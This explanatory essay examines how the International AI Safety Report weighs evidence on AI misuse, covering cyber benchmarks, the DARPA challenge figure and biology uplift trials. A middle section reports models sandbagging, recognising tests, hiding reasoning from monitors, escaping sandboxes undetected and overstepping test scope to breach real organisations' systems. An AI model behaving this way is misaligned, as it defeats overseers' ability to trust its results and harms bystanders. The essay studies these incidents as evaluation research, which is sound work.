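# How consensus scientific reports grade the evidence on AI misuse

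## What the International AI Safety Report is and what it had to grade

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to limit it. Independent researchers write it with the backing of about 30 governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can handle many kinds of task. Part of each full edition deals with misuse, in which people deliberately use these systems to commit crimes, manipulate others, break into computers or develop weapons.

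Evidence on misuse comes in forms that are hard to compare. It can be a company's test of a model on virology questions, a university experiment with volunteers, a case in which an executive transferred millions to a fraudster who had cloned a colleague's voice, or a security team's reconstruction of how a hacking group used a chatbot. The Report has to judge how far each of these supports the claim that AI has made the world more dangerous. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a fixed vocabulary for such judgements. The Report has no such vocabulary and grades the evidence in ordinary prose.

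### Origin, authorship and editions

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the summit chair's statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The brief was to summarise the best existing research without producing new material or making policy recommendations, and every full edition since has also avoided policy recommendations. The Report describes the evidence but doesn't directly say whether it justifies a new law, so a reader with that question relies heavily on how the writers word the description.

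The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in February 2024. They give the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. Where the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The writers must make clear where experts agree, where and why they disagree, and what the limits of the cited evidence are. Because the field moves fast, they may use some sources that have not been peer reviewed. In a press release, the UK government named the IPCC as one inspiration for the rules, though they contain no scale for certainty.

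Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the second full edition was written and reviewed. More than 30 people wrote it, under the chair and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies that build many of the models under assessment could comment on the assessment. The writers chose which comments to take up. The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, Bengio's research institute. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content of the previous edition.

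The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The report is therefore a consensus only in a fairly loose sense. Many experts and government nominees read and criticised the drafts, but no government has endorsed any particular sentence. The 2026 edition lists panel nominations from 29 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States, which had a representative on the two earlier panels, is not on the list.

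The series so far has five publications. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. Its 75 contributors described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and included a section for differing views. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. Two short updates came out that autumn because the field is moving too quickly for one publication a year, according to the first of them, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025). That update, published in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The November update, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition,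 which involved over 100 experts, appeared in February 2026.

### The evidence dilemma

The stated aim of the 2026 edition is to help policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems can change markedly within months, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described much the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

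The dilemma also helps explain why the 2026 edition drops the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It gives two reasons for this focus. The dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, and the report is meant to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's, instead of duplicating them.

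The Report covers these subjects partly because the evidence on them is poor, so we should expect a large share of its findings to be hedged. We can't infer much from that share about how carefully anyone weighed the studies.

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Important results can appear between the cut-off and publication, as happened with the previous edition. Its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication in January, OpenAI shared test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing. Similarly, the 2026 edition's statement that nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish describes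 the record as of late 2025.

### Four kinds of misuse

The chapter on malicious use has four sections, and the evidence in each has a different shape.

The International AI Safety Report's section on criminal content covers fraud with cloned voices, extortion, and fake intimate images, most of them of women and girls. Many cases are documented, but there is very little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. On influence and manipulation, dozens of experiments measure how far AI-generated text or conversation shifts people's beliefs, but evidence of large effects outside the laboratory is scarce. The report finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in cyberattacks, but what difference this has made is uncertain. On biological and chemical weapons, the report relies mostly on tests of models, along with a few experiments with human participants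 that had mixed results. Treaties, secrecy laws and the danger of publishing harmful information restrict what researchers can study in this area.

Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that "the evidence base for these risks is uneven". They say harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities are among the risks that now have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for other risks comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

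Sorting the evidence by topic in this way has limits, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the specific claim. The cyber section of the same edition calls it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. This is compatible with "robust empirical evidence" on AI and cyberattacks, since evidence that attackers use AI can be robust while evidence about the consequences is weak.

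### From a test result to a rise in harm

A person who says that AI helps with some harmful activity X could mean any of these:

1. A model can do X in a test.
2. People do X better with the model than without it.
3. Real actors use the model for X.
4. Harm from X has risen because of the model.

The four steps are an interpretation of the Report's wording and structure, not a scale it publishes. The glossary has separate entries for capabilities, for studies that compare people with and without AI, and for the risk a model adds to what already existed. The section on biological and chemical risks says its main evidence gap is the problem of "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates". The cyber section treats attackers' use of AI and the effect of that use as two findings with different degrees of certainty.

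Each step up needs a premise that the previous step does not supply. For example, in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit to get into a system) that the organisers had planted in real software. This result is evidence for the first claim. The executive summary describes the vulnerabilities as "present in real software" and omits that the organisers planted them.

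Establishing the second claim requires knowing what people could do without the system. The competitors' systems also had conventional security tools to work with. One cannot tell from the 77% how many of the flaws a skilled analyst would have found with those tools alone, or whether someone less skilled could have operated the system at all. If existing tools would have found nearly the same flaws, the system adds little even though its capability is real.

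Even if an experiment had shown a large gain, the third claim would still require that people with bad intentions can get such a system and that they prefer it to their existing methods, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Experiments with volunteers cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from observing attackers. AI developers report that state-linked groups have used their models to analyse vulnerabilities that were already public. The Report marks the sources for this with an asterisk, which indicates industry affiliation. Evidence that attackers use AI does not establish the second claim, because they may adopt a tool that does little to make them better at attacking.

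The fourth claim needs a comparison with a world in which attackers had no AI, which nobody can observe. Some kinds of recorded attack have increased, but Bengio and colleagues point out that either better detection or AI assistance could explain this. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and repair them before attackers exploit them. It is quite possible that the number of attackers using AI will rise while the damage they do stays level or falls.

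"Ladder" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the evidence on a higher step can be strong while a lower step remains almost unexamined. This seems roughly true of cyberattacks. For biological weapons, there is more or less steadily less evidence at each higher step, from many test results to a handful of experiments.

### The basic terms

The following terms distinguish these claims. *Demonstrated capability* is what a test has shown an AI system can do, whether or not anyone gains from it. Results depend on the test conditions, so the glossary defines capabilities as what a person or system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as internet search alone. *Observed use* means documented cases of real actors using AI for harm, whatever the effect. The glossary has no entry for observed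 use, although much of the material on crime and cyberattacks describes such cases.

*Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is close to the fourth claim, but that claim concerns harm that has already happened. Risk, as the glossary defines it, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so it can be high before any harm occurs. Researchers could in principle count the losses from voice-cloning fraud and try to work out what share AI caused. Comparable data on a biological weapon would exist only after an attack, so anyone assessing that danger has to estimate it from capability and uplift, which requires extra premises. It would therefore be a mistake to require proof of the fourth claim for every risk before a government takes it seriously.

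Marginal risk also differs from uplift in its baseline. Uplift studies commonly use a person with internet access and no AI as the baseline, while the baseline for marginal risk includes the models that are already out. A new model may help novices much more than a search engine does and still add little marginal risk, if they could have had the same help from a model that anyone can download. But if each developer compares its new model only with the last one released, every comparison may show a small increase, and these can add up to a large increase that none of the comparisons would reveal.

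## Tests of what AI systems can do

Most of the evidence that an AI system can do a harmful task comes from tests. Bengio and colleagues rely on benchmarks, hacking contests and comparisons with human experts. The scores from these tests are easy to quote, but people often leave out the test conditions needed to interpret them.

### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report the share it gets right. For cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues plot the best scores over time on four benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. Cybench uses exercises from professional-level hacking contests. HonestCyberEval covers automated exploitation of software. CyberSOCEval tests whether a model can work out how a piece of malware behaves from logs of its activity,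 which is mostly a defender's job. A model that improves on CyberGym has become better at reproducing known flaws. That skill presumably overlaps with finding new ones, which CyberGym doesn't measure.

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a string of text (the flag) behind each of a set of security puzzles, and a team scores by retrieving it, which leaves little doubt about whether an entrant has succeeded. People can also enter, so the leaderboard lets readers compare AI systems with humans, which a percentage score alone does not. But a rank depends on the puzzles and the other entrants, so one result can overstate a system's skill. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, a professional-level one.

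In an expert comparison, specialists answer the same questions as the model. Among their key points, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, which roughly means working out what went wrong in an experiment. They treat this as evidence that models can supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually pick up by working in a lab. That would matter for misuse because novices are held back partly by a lack of such knowledge.

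The 94% ranks the model against experts and doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly. If most experts get most of the questions wrong, a model can outscore nearly all the experts and still be wrong more often than right. The comparison also depends on whether the experts were answering within their own speciality, and on how much time and reference material they had. Someone with a correct written diagnosis may still be unable to get the experiment to work by hand.

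The same edition's chart of biology and chemistry benchmarks also needs care, because it shows each score as a percentage of an expert baseline, so 100% means parity with the experts. If experts averaged 40% on a test and a model got 60%, the chart would show 150%. Bengio and colleagues conclude from the chart that the leading models have come close to the experts or overtaken them on several of these tests. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that the models have mastered the subject.

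### The 77% figure

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The competition's 77% result appears three times in the 2026 edition, worded differently each time, and readers can trace it to the organisers.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for around 143 hours with no human intervention, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old ones, so that they could not have been in any model's training data. A system earned points for an input that demonstrated a flaw and more points for a patch that fixed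 it.

The organisers' account, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that the competitors' systems found 54 of the planted flaws "in total". DARPA first put the number planted at 70, which gives 77%, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the result in that form, crediting the finalists jointly. Contest slides in *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, also label the discovery rates as aggregate results. DARPA has since added an editor's note correcting the number of planted flaws in the final to 63, which means the finalists found 86% of them.

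The 77% therefore belonged to seven systems together, and DARPA has withdrawn it. The versions in circulation differ as follows.

| Version | Who found the flaws | Share of what | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Dive | The finalists together | 77%, or 54 of 70 planted flaws | Nothing; it matches DARPA's first count |
| CyberScoop | "The models" | 77% of flaws in the final scoring round | The underlying counts are gone |
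| DARPA, corrected | The competitors' systems in total | 86%, or 54 of 63 planted flaws | The number planted falls |
| Bengio and colleagues, main text on cyberattacks | One AI system | 77% of planted flaws | A joint result becomes one system's |
| Bengio and colleagues, key points on cyberattacks | One AI agent | 77% of flaws in real software | The planting disappears and a ranking appears |
| Bengio and colleagues, executive summary | One AI agent | 77% of flaws "present in real software" | The planting disappears |

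The most damaging omission is probably the word "planted" (DARPA's term is "synthetic"). The organisers could calculate a percentage only because they had planted the flaws themselves and knew the total. The systems also found unplanted flaws, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 according to Zhang and colleagues, but these can't be given as a percentage because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

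According to the key points, the 77% placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. DARPA's final had only seven entrants, all of them machines, so the ranking comes from somewhere else. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest that fits the numbers. Their organisation, Palisade Research, held it in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box. 403 teams registered, and the best AI entrant came 20th, which is the top 5%. Only 158 teams solved anything, and among those the same agent was in the top 13%. It seems very likely that somebody merged the two results while shortening the text.

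At least one of these slips understates what AI can do, since the corrected discovery rate is higher than the one in the 2026 edition. An accurate sentence would be that seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real open-source software. Even the corrected DARPA page gives 68% as the proportion of "identified" flaws that were patched, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

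To see how much of this was due to AI, Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on the same programs. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Theirs found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and the AI systems found 22 that it missed. The finalists found 54 in total by DARPA's count, which suggests that about 32 of those were within reach of the fuzzer. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, so most of the AI systems' extra finds were in Java.

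This comparison somewhat favours the fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues pointed it only at the parts of each program they knew to be vulnerable, whereas the finalists' systems had to search everything and manage their own computers for six days. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching there. Still, the 22 extra flaws are decent evidence that language models add something beyond existing tools, and better evidence than the headline percentage.

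### Why a score can be too high

Contamination is the best-known problem. If a test's questions or answers were in the training data, the model may be recalling a solution instead of working one out. DARPA's organisers wrote new flaws to avoid this. A benchmark of known flaws in public software is in principle more exposed to contamination, since descriptions of the flaws and their fixes may well be online.

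Another problem is that most cyber tests measure isolated skills, whereas a real attacker has to complete several steps in sequence, choosing a target, finding a way in, staying inside and then getting something out. If an attack takes ten steps and a system manages each with 90% reliability, it completes the whole sequence only about 35% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Bengio and colleagues also point out that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

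The choice of tasks also has a large effect on how capable an AI agent appears. Petrov and Volkov describe two contests that show this. For the first, in March, they picked puzzles that an agent could solve on its own machine, and set the difficulty so that an earlier agent of theirs would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger event for which over 8,000 human teams had registered. The best agent, CAI, had solved 19 of 20 puzzles in the first contest but solved only 20 of 62 in this one. It came 859th, which is still around the top 10%.

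Rank can even depend on when someone checks the leaderboard. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's makers, reports that CAI was sixth overall during the first three hours of the March contest. The makers then paused it, and it finished 20th.

### Why a score can be too low

In Cyber Apocalypse, one of Palisade's agents solved only 5 of the 62 challenges, after solving 19 of 20 the week before. Petrov and Volkov blame the software around the model, which they had not designed to interact with external machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required such interaction, so the low score was mostly due to the set-up.

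A test can understate a model's ability because of poor elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability. Petrov and Volkov collect some extreme cases. The original success rates on Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 were 5% and 24% for two kinds of memory flaw. Google's security researchers raised them to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. On another benchmark, InterCode-CTF, the reported success rate was up to 40% until a different team spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92%.

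With gaps this large, a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A high score is better evidence that it can, unless contamination explains the result. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction, because nobody knows in advance how much a better set-up would add. Petrov and Volkov propose paying outsiders to compete at elicitation, and their own contests cost $7,500 in prizes. Three entrants each solved 19 puzzles with very different amounts of effort. CAI's team had spent about 500 hours on its design, another entrant had spent 17, and Palisade used an off-the-shelf coding agent with a suitable prompt.

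When several entrants score 19 out of 20, a test can no longer show which agent is better or how much better they could become. *Cybersecurity AI* suggests that autonomous agents had reached a performance ceiling on standard challenges of this type, since the leading AI scores were so close together, but the tie is stronger evidence of the contest's limits.

Engineering failures can hide ability too. Several systems in DARPA's final crashed or stopped partway through, including those that came second and third. Zhang and colleagues found that stability and accuracy largely decided the ranking, and they warn that a missing score may reflect a breakdown instead of a lack of skill. A person could have restarted a system that failed. Bengio and colleagues raise the same issue for misuse. A fully autonomous test counts an attack as failed if the system gets stuck at a step that a human could easily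 handle, but a criminal using the system could do that step themselves.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe the evaluation gap in two slightly different ways. In the executive summary, they write that performance on pre-deployment tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In the chapter on capabilities, they write that such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are more complicated.

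Weak elicitation can make test scores understate practical ability, so it would be a mistake for an evaluator to treat scores as an upper limit or to be reassured by a poor result on a dangerous task. The executive summary's wording is therefore the safer one when assessing misuse. It also fits the biology section, where Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk.

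The gap also exists partly because tests serve different purposes. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how often the assistant succeeds in everyday use. Someone worried about a serious attack may care more about whether it can succeed at all, given many attempts and a determined user. A 20% success rate could therefore be too low for the company but high enough to alarm the person worried about an attack.

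### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. For example, a model might give wrong answers to questions about weapons because they look like a test. A model that sandbagged would appear safer than it was. To sandbag only when tested, it would first have to recognise the test.

The 2026 edition lists among its key developments that it had "become more common" for models to distinguish test settings from real use. That wording now looks too mild. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese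 models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

The 96% is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without acting differently. Anthropic's own measure for the same model is stricter. It counts the transcripts in which signs of test awareness inside the model connect to a concrete choice. The figure was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains this measure but objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

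Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

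A small experiment on another model points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, since the added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

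Both experiments measured the models' conduct, which limits what they show about misuse. Neither gives direct evidence on whether a model would conceal what it knows about virology. Test awareness is therefore a good reason to trust test scores less, but there is little reason yet to assume that the scores are systematically too low.

Evaluators who suspect sandbagging often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this check may be getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In one of their tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take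 a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The absence of any mention of a test in a transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hadn't noticed it was being tested.

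### What newer results overtake

One of the cyber section's key points is that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously. Tests that went wrong show that this is out of date as a statement about ability.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January 2026, the month before the 2026 edition came out, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

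In a separate incident in July, AISI testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was targeting were part of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Models therefore pose a problem both when they recognise tests and when they mistake the real world for one.

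These incidents show that a model can get into a real system with nobody guiding it. They weaken the edition's point that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real-world attack potential, since in these cases the ability did carry over. The incidents are not misuse, because no criminal directed the models, and in all of them the testers were working without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. They also don't show how often such an attempt would succeed against a well-defended target.

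AISI's December results also include a controlled cyber test in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The 45% figure is arguably more relevant to misuse, since an attacker would look for a way around the refusals.

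Tests of this kind are likely to become safer but, in one respect, less realistic. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and was able to resume most of its testing by October under tighter internet controls. AISI had originally allowed internet access to give the models the tools an attacker would have. Restricting that access protects bystanders, but it may also widen the evaluation gap.

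In biology, newer results have mostly reinforced the 2026 edition's conclusions. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report appeared in December 2025, just after the edition's cut-off for evidence. It rated models' knowledge of biology and chemistry as well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also described agents with access to search and code as increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Evaluators publish less about biology than about hacking, and Bengio and colleagues note that some withhold all their results because of the risk of misuse. Even if evaluators published everything, measuring how much a novice could do with a model's help would still require experiments with human participants.

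## Experiments on whether AI helps people do harmful tasks

In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to people who have an AI system and people who don't, and compare how they do. Few such studies exist for weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list ten earlier ones with human participants, most of them on biology alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

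### How an uplift study works

In the largest laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and the results appear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

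Researchers first recruit people who resemble the users they worry about. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. We can infer little about a trained biologist with bad intentions from such a group. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps skilled people or people who know almost nothing.

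An independent statistician used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to one arm of the trial and 76 to the other. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked the AI, and their success would have looked like an effect of the AI. Random assignment tends to spread talent and motivation evenly only when the groups are large. With eight or ten people in each arm, two unusually able participants in one arm can change the result.

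The trial's baseline group could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore estimated how much the models could help if that safeguard failed.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of three core tasks, in advance, so they could not pick whichever measure looked best afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

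Scoring is much less exact when the product is a written plan, because experts have to judge whether it would work. Gupta and colleagues had a panel of scientists and a panel of terrorism and security specialists read hypothetical attack plans. Neither panel knew which plans involved AI. The scientists gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of getting as far as an attack, and the security specialists gave the same plans 25%.

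The last step is to calculate an effect size and a confidence interval. The effect size is how much better one arm did than the other, either as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Strictly, a 95% interval comes from a method that would include the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. Small studies give wide intervals. If the interval for a difference includes zero, researchers usually call the result "not significant".

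### Why the tasks are proxies

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Bengio and colleagues warn that research on AI assistance with weapons could inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results also creates an information hazard, meaning the information may itself be harmful to share. For example, a careful account of where novices got stuck and how they got past it would be useful to an attacker.

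Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, and each kind leaves out something important. Some researchers keep the dangerous subject but stop at a written plan, which doesn't show whether it would work or whether its author could carry it out. Hong and colleagues had people do real laboratory work, but on a harmless virus. They also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks. A person who succeeds under these conditions might not be able to set up a laboratory.

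The same concerns affect what gets published. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing the study by Hong and colleagues before authorising its release. Other evaluators withhold their results, and Bengio and colleagues add that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI. If people withhold alarming results more often than reassuring ones, which seems likely, the published studies will understate uplift by an amount that outsiders cannot determine.

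### The first trials

The early results were null or small. Gupta and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by RAND, a US research institute. The trial randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The P value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

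OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, gave 50 experts and 50 students either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. Gupta and colleagues described the uplift as "at most mild" and not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, a study that checks twenty measures at the usual 5% threshold will, on average, find one "significant" effect even if there are none. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old.

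Anthropic's early trials had similar results. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift, and a later laboratory trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. Anthropic reported its best-known trial in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing. On its Frontier Red Team page, Anthropic explains that it chose the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to AI.

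Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the assisted groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues report uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

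According to Bengio and colleagues, AI gave "substantial assistance" in this trial. A score two and a half times as high could mean a rise from 10 points out of 100 to 25 or from 36 to 90, and these would have very different implications. Gupta and colleagues also call the statistics purely descriptive, with no significance test. With so few people in each group, I would treat the direction of the effect as fairly credible and its size as very uncertain.

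### The trial that the 2026 edition was waiting for

Bengio and colleagues mention one more study of novices, whose results were not yet out. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, had jointly funded it. The study is almost certainly the Active Site trial, because Hong and colleagues name the Forum as a funder and their paper came out in February 2026, the same month as the 2026 edition.

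The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore describes a positive trend.

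Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. But it uses far more of the data than the main result, which is based on nine successes.

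### What "not significant" leaves open

The main result can serve as a worked example. The success rates were 0.052 with AI and 0.066 without, a difference of −0.014, or −1.4 percentage points. To get the interval we need the standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the trial:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

Each term is a success rate times the corresponding failure rate, divided by the number of people in that arm. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, on either side of the difference, from roughly −9 to +6 points. This textbook formula gives a slightly too narrow interval when successes are so rare. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives about −10 to +7.

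The data therefore fit a harmful effect, no effect or a gain of 6 points, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate of the internet arm. Hong and colleagues express the result as a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At one end, AI cuts success by three quarters, and at the other it multiplies success by 2.6. (The upper limits of the two intervals don't match exactly because the internet arm's true success rate is uncertain too.)

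Hong and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around an assumed effect, and a separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had made its own forecasts.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
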